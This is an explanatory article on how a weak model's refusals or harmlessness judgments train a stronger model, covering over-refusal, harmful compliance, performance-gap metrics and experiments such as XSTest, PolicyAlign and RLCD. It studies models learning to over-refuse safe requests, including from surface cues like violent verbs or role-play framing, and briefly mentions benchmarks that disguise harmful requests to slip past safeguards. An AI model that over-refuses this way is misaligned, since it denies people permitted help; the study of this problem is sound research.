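# Teaching a strong model when to refuse: imitating a weak model's refusals or optimizing against its harmlessness judgments

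## What does it mean for a weak model to teach a stronger one when to refuse?

Companies train the language models behind their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. This training requires some indication of which responses are acceptable across many requests. Human annotators can provide it, and since about 2022 developers have also used other language models. Sometimes the supervising model is less capable than the model it trains. The weaker model can write refusals for the stronger one to copy, or it can read responses and pick out the less harmful ones. Its mistakes affect the stronger model differently in each case, and researchers want to know whether the stronger model can learn to refuse more sensibly than the weaker model would.

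### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

A refusal policy is a model's tendency to refuse, partly help or comply, depending on the request. It can fail through harmful compliance, when the model helps with a request it should have refused, or through over-refusal, when the model refuses a request it should have answered. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, but *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

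Their test suite therefore covers both errors. It has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, becomes "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2 chat model, under its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without a safety prompt refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe ones than any other model tested. These models are from 2023 and the percentages are dated, but they show why you can learn little about a refusal policy from a single refusal rate.

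Many responses fall between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer OpenAI training method whose reward penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. A model trained this way can withhold the actionable part of an answer and still explain the general subject. A test that records only "refused" or "complied" does not distinguish that response from a flat refusal.

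### Weak judge, student and strong ceiling

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the experimental design that most later work follows. They fine-tune a small model, the weak judge, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They train a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance, the strong ceiling, is an estimate of what the student could do with faultless supervision.

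The small model stands in for human supervisors. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) argues that humans will be weak supervisors of systems that produce, for instance, millions of lines of code that even experts cannot check. Researchers experimenting on such a system would not have the correct answers to compare its output against. When a small model supervises instead, they can withhold the correct answers from the stronger model and use them to measure how far it went beyond its supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) justifies the setup in the same way.

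Training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, errors included. The student might still outperform its supervisor, because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well enough that imperfect labels can elicit the right behaviour. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution in treating this setup as an analogy for humans supervising stronger models. Future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's students imitate the errors of small models. Pretraining text also already contains a great deal of human judgment, which may make the right behaviour artificially easy to elicit. This second problem is probably acute for refusal, since the web contains many explanations of what is dangerous and many examples of chatbots declining to help with it.

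### Writing refusals and judging them

A weak model that supplies a demonstration reads a request $x$ and writes a complete response $y$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the student so that it assigns $y$ a high probability, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Imitation trains the strong model to predict every token of the weak model's refusal. The loss gives each token equal weight, whether it conveys the decision to refuse, the stated reason or the tone of the apology.

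A weak model that supplies harmlessness judgments writes nothing for the student to copy. The student or some other model writes the responses, and the weak judge either gives each a score or picks the less harmful of two. Researchers usually turn pairwise verdicts into a reward model, a function $r$ that scores any response, by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

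Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps the student close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization trains the student directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from a model's judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard argument for having people judge responses instead of writing them: harmlessness is hard to specify as one correct response, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They are discussing human annotators, and whether comparing is also easier for a small language model has to be tested. They also note that only differences in reward affect the formula. A pairwise verdict therefore cannot express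 that both responses are unacceptable, and a judge given two responses that both help with something dangerous must still prefer one.

Suppose the weak model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows how three differently trained models answer the question "How can I kill a Python process?". One apologizes for being unable to assist with "illegal or harmful activities", another advises against killing the process and suggests restarting the computer, and the third explains the "kill" command. If asked for a demonstration, a word-driven weak model would write something like the apology, and SFT would push the student toward it. The form of the demonstration also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), sample refusals in the prompt made models refuse harmless requests when the samples explicitly stated a refusal, but not when they gave only the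 rationale.

When the same weak model acts as a judge, the damage it does depends on which responses it compares. If one is the apology and the other gives the "kill" command, it prefers the apology, and the student learns to over-refuse. If both are working explanations of the command, both contain the alarming word, so the word doesn't favor either one and the student goes on answering.

The opposite case is a request in plain household or workplace vocabulary whose only practical use is to injure someone. When the weak model is asked to demonstrate a response, nothing in the wording alerts it, so it helps. The strong model learns to comply, although the help it copies goes no further than what the weak model knew. When the weak model instead judges the strong model's responses, it has an extra chance to notice the danger, because a response that spells out injurious steps may contain the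 alarming content that the request avoided. If it still misses the danger, it may reward the more forthcoming response, which is a worse outcome than copying the weak model's help because a more capable model wrote the response.

Published pipelines mix the two arrangements. *Constitutional AI* (2022) first fine-tunes a model on responses that a model has criticized and revised, then trains it further on a model's comparisons between pairs of its own responses. Because the second stage starts from the fine-tuned model, it shows more about what judgments add to demonstrations than about what they achieve alone. The label "SFT" is also ambiguous. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with RLAIF on labels from weak models, but its SFT student imitates whichever of two existing responses the weak model chose, neither of which the weak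 model wrote.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two weak judges are each wrong about 20 requests in a test of 200. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second wrongly labels answers to 20 safe requests as harmful, and all 20 requests contain a word such as "kill" or "shoot". Both judges are 90% accurate, but they teach a student different things. A student trained on the first judge's verdicts sees mostly correct verdicts on every kind of request and can't predict the mistakes. With the second judge, the student can predict the mistakes perfectly from a simple rule, and training rewards it for learning that rule.

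Burns and colleagues tested this contrast with artificial labels on a set of science questions. They flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's, and students trained on them were substantially more accurate than the labels. When the labels came instead from a weak model whose every decision the student could reproduce, the student was barely more accurate than that model. The students were simple classifiers and the experiment included no refusals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to teaching a model when to refuse.

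A 2026 theoretical result explains the pattern in an idealized case. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that fits the closest function it can represent to the weak labels, under squared error. Split the supervisor's error $e$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it cannot, and let $A$ be the error the student would have after training on correct labels. Then

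$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

The student filters out $e_\perp$ and inherits all of $e_\parallel$, so it beats its supervisor exactly when $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, while the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theorem covers learners that are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Still, a large model can easily represent a rule like "refuse when the request contains 'kill'", and Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to this kind of oversensitivity to particular words. That is a reason to expect the student to inherit its supervisor's refusal errors.

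The two training objectives also treat random errors differently. If a weak model randomly refuses one safe request in ten, a student that fits its demonstrations perfectly will also refuse about 10% of safe requests when it samples its responses. A reward model fitted to comparisons with one verdict in ten flipped still scores the better response higher, because most of the verdicts are correct, so optimization trains the student towards that response. With enough data, judgments therefore have an advantage over demonstrations when errors are random, but not when they are systematic, because the reward model then learns the wrong ranking.

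### Measuring how much of the gap the student closes

Most weak-to-strong experiments report performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak judge}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak judge}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than the weak model, and 1 means that it matched the strong ceiling. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak model was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the strong ceiling 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A less capable student was only 60.7% accurate but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

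PGR also depends on how easily the student can copy the weak labels. When the same researchers appended the weak label to every prompt in their language tasks, average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

PGR is also hard to interpret for refusals because it needs performance to be a single number. If that number is accuracy over a mixture of safe and harmful requests, a student that corrects only over-refusals can have the same PGR as one that corrects only harmful compliance, and a different mixture would change both figures. A method with a high PGR in one setting also may not work in another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents searching for training methods raised PGR on a chat-preference dataset to 0.97, against 0.23 for the best method that two human researchers had tuned. One of the agents' top methods produced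 a gain within the noise when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure. The datasets were binary classification tasks, so the student received labels rather than written responses, although Anthropic's summary of this work describes the weak teacher as demonstrating ideal outputs.

### Three meanings of exceeding the judge

Researchers use different tests to support the claim that a student outperformed its weak judge. The most common test gives the student a request with two existing responses and checks whether it prefers the one that the reference labels favour. Burns and colleagues use this test in their reward-modeling experiments and leave out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. The first experiments in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also use it, on pairs from a harmlessness dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*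 (2026), the student is a reward model that outputs a score. These students never write a refusal. They may be useful for training another model, but their accuracy doesn't show whether that model would refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process.

Measuring whether the student writes better responses requires another test, in which the student sees only the request and someone grades its response. Röttger and colleagues graded chatbots this way, with two human annotations per prompt, though not in a weak-to-strong experiment. A student can pass this test without being better than the weak model at judging responses. It may write better responses than the weak model does, and have needed the weak model only to tell good responses from bad ones.

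The most demanding claim is that the student is right where the judge is wrong. To check it, researchers have to look separately at the examples the judge got wrong, as Burns and colleagues do when they measure how often students repeat their supervisor's mistakes. A student that scores higher than its judge on the same test must have corrected some of the judge's errors, but a student that scores lower may have corrected some too. Suppose a judge is right on 70 examples out of 100, and its student corrects 12 of the 30 errors but gets 15 of the other 70 examples wrong. The student's overall score is then 67, despite those 12 corrections.

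Related research examines blind spots, the regions where a weak judge is uncertain or wrong. When a conflicting goal makes a student less harmless, Yang and colleagues measure how much of that loss occurs on examples the student knows and the weak model does not. Osooli and colleagues measure the share of a student's errors in which the student is confident and the weak model is close to undecided. An undecided judge may still have been right, so neither figure is a direct count of corrected or repeated mistakes. Some of the students in Osooli and colleagues were trained to write responses with reinforcement learning, but the confidence scores come from the probability that each student assigns to two responses already in the dataset, not from responses it writes.

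## What does a strong model learn from a weak model's refusals?

To teach by demonstration, researchers first fine-tune the weak model on a limited set of requests with responses that people wrote or approved. They then give the weak model new requests and fine-tune the strong model on all the responses it writes. The requests have to be new because the weak model could partly repeat correct responses it had trained on, which would make it seem to understand what to refuse better than it does.

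### Why fine-tuning copies mistakes

A weak model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Its behaviour on a request $x$ is therefore a probability distribution $q(y \mid x)$ over responses, and the demonstrations are samples from that distribution. Averaged over them, the SFT loss is the cross-entropy between the weak model and the student $p_\theta$, which splits into two parts:

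$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part of the loss, the entropy $H(q)$, measures how varied the weak model's responses are, and the student cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the student's distribution over responses is identical to the weak model's. The student with the lowest possible loss therefore refuses the same requests as the weak model, equally often and in the same words, because the loss does not distinguish sound refusals from mistaken ones.

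The student's refusals also depend on how it picks its responses. Suppose a weak model receives 1,000 safe requests, of which 100 contain a violent verb. It refuses 60% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, with no further pattern, which makes 60 + 45 = 105 needless refusals. A student that has matched these rates and samples its responses will also make about 105. If it always gives the likelier kind of response, it refuses all of the 100 and none of the 900. This removes the random errors but extends the systematic ones to every request with a violent verb, so the total only falls to 100.

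### How a copy can improve on the original

A student that trains on a finite set of demonstrations usually doesn't reach the lowest possible loss, and this can help it. A 2025 LessWrong post compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

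Something similar can happen with refusals. Say the weak model refuses a question about killing a Python process but answers the same question about a Linux process. If the student represents the two questions almost identically, it can't easily copy both responses, because learning the mistaken refusal would raise its loss on the other question. It will probably give both questions whichever response is more common among similar requests. This helps only if the weak model is usually right on those requests.

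The post's author expects the advantage to disappear eventually, since a strong enough student with enough data can learn the typos too. It's unclear how strong the student would have to be. The author points out that emulating an old games console takes far more computing power than the console had, so a student may need to be much stronger than the weak model to reproduce its quirks exactly.

### The misfit theorem

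Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must improve on its supervisor. Their result concerns models that output a number, such as a harm score. Let $f^*$ be the correct scores, $f_w$ the weak model's scores and $f_s$ the scores of the student trained on them, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

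$$d(f_s, f^*) \;\le\; d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The last term, the misfit, is how far the student still disagrees with the weak labels after training. The student's error is lower than the weak model's by at least that amount.

For example, suppose two paraphrases of a harmless request both deserve a harm score of 0. The weak model scores them 0.6 and 0.2, and the student can only give both the same score. Under squared loss, it learns to give both 0.4. The weak model's average squared error is 0.20, the misfit between the two models is 0.04, and the student's error is 0.16. The student has removed the inconsistency between the weak model's scores but kept their average bias. If the weak model had scored both paraphrases 0.4, the student would have copied those scores, so the misfit would have been 0 and the student would have been no more accurate than the weak model.

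The proof is geometric. Training under squared loss finds the function closest to the weak model's among those the student can learn. If those functions form a convex set that contains the correct function, the lines from the student to the weak model and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras. Li and Cai's split of the supervisor's error describes the same geometry, and their condition for a gain is easiest to meet when the student can represent the correct function exactly.

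Convexity means that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when researchers freeze the student's network and train only a final linear layer. The theorem also requires that this layer can express the correct function and that training finds the best fit. Charikar and colleagues relax these two requirements by adding error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the amount of data grows.

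These extra terms can be large. In experiments on synthetic data and essay scores, the gain was close to the misfit. But on ESOL, a dataset of molecular properties, the estimated upper limit on one student's squared error was −0.89, even though a squared error can't be negative and the actual one was 1.39. When the more capable model instead supplied the labels and the less capable one learned from them, the misfit corresponded to how much less accurate the student was than its supervisor. A student that disagrees with its supervisor about refusals is therefore not necessarily improving on it.

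The theorem doesn't carry over directly to written refusals. SFT on text minimizes cross-entropy over tokens instead of squared error. It also usually changes the whole network, so the set of models that training can reach may not be convex, meaning that an average of two of them may not be reachable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) offers a bound that doesn't need convexity. Charikar and colleagues say that their theory does not cover classification, where the type of error may matter. Even a version that covered text would bound only the average loss, which a student could lower by predicting ordinary answers better while still refusing the wrong requests.

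### Reversing the divergence

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the guarantee to classification, but this requires swapping the two models in the loss. The student minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, whereas ordinary SFT minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also train a weighted average of many output layers, about 100 in some experiments, to approximate a convex set.

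Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the weak model perfectly, but they can rank students differently when a perfect match is impossible. Suppose the weak model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and helps 10% of the time, and the student can learn only to refuse 99.9% of the time or to refuse 60% of the time. Forward KL is 0.37 for the first policy and 0.23 for the second, so SFT would select the second, which helps 40% of the time. Forward KL is higher for the first policy because it heavily penalizes a student for almost ruling out something the weak model sometimes does. Reverse KL is 0.10 for the first policy and 0.31 for the second, so minimizing it would select the student that almost always refuses.

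That is an improvement only because the weak model was usually right. If it refused a harmless question 90% of the time, the same calculation would favour a student that refused it 99.9% of the time. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved a similar guarantee in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, and they warn that reverse KL may amplify a weak model's biases.

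They also tested the two losses on harmlessness data. Each student saw a request with two existing responses and had to identify the preferred one, so the tests measured its judgment rather than the refusals it would write. With GPT-2 models of four sizes, reverse KL led to higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 comparisons, six on harmlessness data and six on helpfulness data. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the advantage on harmlessness data shrank to between 0.07 and 0.22 percentage points. Even the largest gap is smaller than the 0.25-point standard deviation of the forward-KL result across three runs, so the difference at this scale may be noise.

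A student can learn to choose correctly even when many of its labels are randomly wrong. In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of the weak labels. With 30% swapped, at most about 70% of the labels could be correct, yet a GPT-2 Large student trained on them with the standard forward KL loss chose correctly on 91.3% of test pairs, compared with 94.0% when 10% were swapped. The smaller GPT-2 Medium fell to 81.7% with forward KL but reached 90.0% with reverse KL. With half the labels swapped, which leaves almost no information in them, accuracy ranged from 27% to 60% depending on the models and the loss. Each figure comes from a single run.

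This test understates the effect of random noise, because a student that only slightly favours the right response scores the same as one that is certain. If that student sampled its own responses, it would often give the wrong one.

Using reverse KL for written responses also changes the procedure, since

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

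The average is now over responses that the student writes, and the weak model has to score each one by the probability it would have given it. A fixed set of demonstrations is therefore no longer enough, and the method falls somewhere between demonstrating and judging.

### An experiment with GPT-1 and GPT-2

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tried to go beyond the classification tasks of earlier work. They used very small models from 2018 and 2019. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on the safety and legal tasks, and the toxicity task used GPT-1 as well as GPT-2.

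| Measure | Weak model | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, one weak model | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Safety score, several weak models voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |
| Toxicity of written text (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.627, printed as 0.373 |

The safety score measures how accurately the models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, not whether they refuse them. The dataset had 6,421 unsafe prompts from two collections of harmful requests and 5,047 safe ones that ChatGPT wrote when the researchers asked it for lists of "safe and useful prompts". The two groups probably differ in topic and tone, so a model could tell many of them apart without making the fine distinctions that XSTest requires. The student still recovered less than a fifth of the gap.

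In the voting experiment, Ye and colleagues trained several weak models on resampled data and combined their labels. They describe the improvement as significant, but the student's accuracy rose by only 0.004. The weak models' accuracy rose by 0.006, which narrowed the gap to be recovered. PGR fell because the student recovered a smaller share of that gap.

The toxicity experiment comes closer to testing imitation, because it scored text that the models wrote. The models continued prompts from a web-text dataset, and Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, scored the continuations. The student's text was less toxic on average than the weak model's. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but by their own formula it should be

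$$\frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = \frac{-0.037}{-0.059} \approx 0.627$$

The printed figure is 0.022 divided by 0.059, the share of the gap that the student did not close. The result is therefore better than the paper reports, and in this case imitation produced better text than the demonstrator's. It is weak evidence about refusal, though, because a model can continue a sentence politely without deciding whether to help someone.

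The only direct evidence about a refusal decision is a case study. The weak model and the student both recognized the safe prompt as safe, but both failed to recognize the unsafe one as unsafe and answered it. One example can't establish a rate of harmful compliance, but it matches what one would expect from the SFT loss when the weak model doesn't notice the danger.

### What refusal examples teach besides the rule

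A strong model can learn to refuse more often than the weak model it imitates simply because refusals tend to start with the same few words, while answers can start in many ways. Suppose a weak model refuses a safe request 30% of the time, always beginning with "Sorry", and its answers are split evenly between ten other first words. "Sorry" then has a probability of 30%, and each of the other words has 7%. A student that copied these probabilities and always chose the most likely next word would begin with "Sorry" every time, so it would over-refuse far more than the weak model.

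Students can also learn to over-refuse from competent demonstrators. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on safe demonstrations from a strong language model. They also tested their own method, PolicyAlign, which uses no demonstrations. The student writes a response, and a teacher copy of the same model, with a written safety policy in its prompt, supplies probabilities for each token. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's token probabilities.

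| Student | Measure | Before training | After SFT | After PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful compliance | 19.3% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| | Safe XSTest requests answered | 92.0% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful compliance | 31.5% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| | Safe XSTest requests answered | 94.4% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful compliance | 23.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| | Safe XSTest requests answered | 96.4% | 80.0% | 90.4% |

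The harmful-compliance figures are averages over four benchmarks, two of which disguise the requests to get around a model's safeguards. SFT greatly lowered harmful compliance on average, but all three students became less willing to answer safe requests. They also got worse at unrelated tasks. Qwen2.5 7B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 53.4 to 40.4 after SFT, compared with 54.2 after PolicyAlign.

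Bad refusals in the demonstrations are probably not the main explanation, though there may have been some. PolicyAlign's training requests are all harmful. If the SFT examples were too, refusing was always the right response, and a student could fit them by becoming more inclined to refuse anything. The comparison doesn't show that reverse KL prevents this, because PolicyAlign also changes the teacher and trains on the student's own responses. A reinforcement-learning baseline also answered more safe requests than SFT on all three models, though only slightly more on Qwen2.5 7B.

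A student can also unintentionally learn to refuse requests because of surface cues. To make models harder to trick, developers often train them to refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play or a translation exercise. If only harmful requests appear in these disguises, the student can learn to refuse any request in that form. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, measured this kind of over-refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe requests that models find difficult to recognize as safe. Ordinary SFT on refusals raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on them from 25.7% to 78.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 30.9% to 75.4%. Testing the Llama model only on XSTest's safe prompts would have missed the problem, because its refusal rate there fell from 14.4% to 11.6%.

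Adding safe requests to the training data did not reduce over-refusal by itself. Qwen2.5 7B had an over-refusal rate of 65.6% on OR-Bench-Hard after training on harmful requests alone. The rate rose to 72.7% when ordinary safe requests were added, and to 76.0% when the safe requests were disguised in the same way as the harmful ones. It fell to 52.9%, still about twice the rate before training, when the safe requests were undisguised and the student also had to restate the underlying request before responding.

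A more elaborate method did better. Wu, Tong and colleagues grouped the disguised versions of each request and compared the student's most likely refusing word with its most likely answering word. They added two terms to the SFT loss. The first penalizes the student for leaning towards refusal in some versions of a request and towards answering in others. The second pushes each group towards the correct decision. Over-refusal was 74.5% with the first term alone, 48.7% with the second alone and 17.4% with both, while the student also refused more of the harmful requests than before training.

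The results depended on the model and the settings. With the same method, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate was 38.9%, still higher than it had been originally, and some changes to the loss settings pushed Qwen2.5 7B's rate above 49%. The researchers trained each model on its own refusals, and they knew which requests were harmful. If a weak model had to decide which requests were harmful, the term that makes the student consistent would help spread any mistake to every disguised version of the request.

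## How accurate are weak judges of harmlessness, and can a student correct them?

Small models acting as judges have sometimes done worse than a coin toss at recognizing good refusals, even though this seems easier than writing them. Their accuracy depends partly on the question researchers ask them. How much their mistakes matter depends on what the next model learns from their answers.

### From a written rule to a label

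In *RLCD* (2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues rebuilt the pairwise judging step of *Constitutional AI* with Meta's LLaMA models. The judge's prompt contains a conversation, one instruction picked at random from a set of 16, and two responses labelled (A) and (B). The instruction might be to choose the less harmful response, for instance, or the more ethical and moral one. The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers use the judge's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words to produce a soft label, such as 0.58 for one response and 0.42 for the other.

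Those two numbers come from a real case in which a user wanted to make an insulting claim about someone. Both responses went along with it, so they differed little in harmlessness. Yet the 7-billion-parameter judge's preference between them was stronger than its preference in about 60% of pairs.

A scalar judge scores one response at a time. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial model called Jev, which answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. The question is whether the response would meaningfully help someone harm people, property or society. If Jev gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the response scores $1-p$. Two dangerous responses can therefore both score close to zero, whereas a pairwise verdict can't show that both are dangerous.

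The wording of the rule also determines what counts as a mistake. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judges to treat a response as safe if it is incoherent, repetitive or a refusal. A judge that followed this rule perfectly would rate a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process as safe. Lee and colleagues' question about harm has the same gap, so they also ask whether the response declines or deflects the request. On harmless requests, they reward the student more when it does neither. This works because the researchers know in advance which requests are harmless. A weak model that had to sort the requests itself could make mistakes there too.

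In most weak-to-strong experiments, researchers fine-tune the judge on pairs that people have already labelled. The judge gets no written rule, so it has to learn from the examples what people objected to.

### What a reward model makes of wrong verdicts

Researchers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single numerical score. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two responses into the probability $p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$ that $y_1$ is the better one.

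If the judge gave $y_1$ a probability of $q$, training minimizes

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, which means that the reward model is aiming for a particular gap between the two scores:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A soft label of 0.58 asks for a gap of about 0.32.

The same formula shows how random errors affect the reward model's scores. Suppose one response in each pair is clearly less harmful, and the judge picks the wrong one 30% of the time, with no pattern to its mistakes. The reward model can then do no better than predict that the less harmful response wins 70% of the time, so it learns a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With 10% errors, the gap would be about 2.20. The noise shrinks the gap, but the less harmful response still scores higher, so the reward model would rank all of these pairs correctly even though only 70% of its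 labels were correct.

The reward model needs enough comparisons of each kind. With only 11, there is about an 8% chance that most of them are wrong. That chance becomes negligible with a few hundred.

More data doesn't help when the judge is usually wrong about one kind of pair. Suppose it compares a refusal with a good answer to a safe request containing a violent verb, and picks the refusal 70% of the time. The learned score of the answer minus that of the refusal is then −0.85, so the refusal ranks higher, and more verdicts from the same judge only confirm that wrong ranking.

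A single accuracy figure can hide that a reward model does worse than its judge on one kind of pair. If pairs with violent verbs make up a tenth of the data, and the judge is right on 30% of them and 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 84%. A reward model that learns the judge's majority verdict for each kind of pair is wrong on every pair with a violent verb and right on all the others, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

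When the judge gives a scalar score, researchers can use that score directly as the reward, as Lee and colleagues do, instead of training a reward model. No reward model then averages out the judge's random errors before they reach the student.

### Worse than chance in 2023

Yang, Klein and colleagues found something close to the reversed case. As a baseline for their own method, they used AI feedback, with LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B judging pairs of responses to conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They trained a preference model (their name for a reward model trained on pairs) on the verdicts and tested it on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. In a later test they used few-shot prompting, putting worked examples of good verdicts in the judge's prompt.

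| Judge that supplied the labels | Worked examples in the prompt | Agreement with people on harmlessness | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | No | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | Yes | 40.6% | not reported |
| LLaMA-30B | Yes | 57.0% | not reported |

Only the larger judge with worked examples led to a preference model that beat the 50% expected from guessing on harmlessness. These figures are the accuracies of preference models trained on the judges' verdicts, not of the judges themselves. Every preference model was built from LLaMA-7B and so was no larger than its judge, which means this wasn't a weak-to-strong experiment.

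A score of 35.6% on so many pairs is too far below 50% to be chance. That preference model had learned something about harmlessness but applied it backwards, so reversing all of its choices would have given 64.4% agreement, more than any model in the harmlessness column. But you would need human labels to know to reverse them.

The preference model also had little confidence in its choices. On average, it gave the response that people preferred a probability of 0.492, which corresponds to a score gap of only −0.03. Yang, Klein and colleagues replaced the 7B judge's soft labels with firm ones, but this made almost no difference. With either kind of label, GPT-4 preferred the responses of a model trained with their method in about 85% of harmlessness comparisons. This is expected under the Bradley–Terry formula, because firmer labels widen a score gap without changing its direction.

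They suggest this may be because a small model asked which response is "less harmful" reacts to the word "harmful" and picks the worse one. They also point out that several of the 16 instructions ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

That conflict seems to be a partial explanation at best, because the results were similar when the researchers used only instructions about harm, toxicity, ethics and offence. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained with their own method 80.3% of the time.

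That method doesn't use a judge. A model writes one response to a prompt that asks for a harmless reply and another to a prompt that asks for a harmful one, and the researchers label the first as better. To see how much the labels mattered, they kept the same pairs and had a judge relabel them. When LLaMA-7B was the judge, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels over the one trained on the judge's labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. When LLaMA-30B was the judge, the figure was 54.6%. The smaller model could apparently write a harmless and a harmful response on request, but could not reliably tell which was which. This is some evidence against the usual argument that comparing responses is easier than writing them.

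Agreement with people was also a poor guide to how the trained model behaved. Without worked examples, LLaMA-30B agreed with people less often than chance, yet the model trained on its judgments avoided harm reasonably well. Adding the examples raised agreement to 57%, but the resulting model gave the same vague apology to many different messages, including one that only mentioned which flight the person had taken. Yang, Klein and colleagues suspect this happened because the examples were only about harmlessness.

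### Can a stronger reward model correct the labels?

Burns and colleagues tested this on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. These comparisons cover human preferences in general, and the results don't separate out harmlessness. In their main example, a model at about GPT-2's level supervised one at about GPT-3.5's level.

The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. EleutherAI later found gains on 21 text-classification datasets with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests that the difficulty lies in preference data rather than in weak supervision generally. Burns and colleagues list the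 difference between the two kinds of task as an open question.

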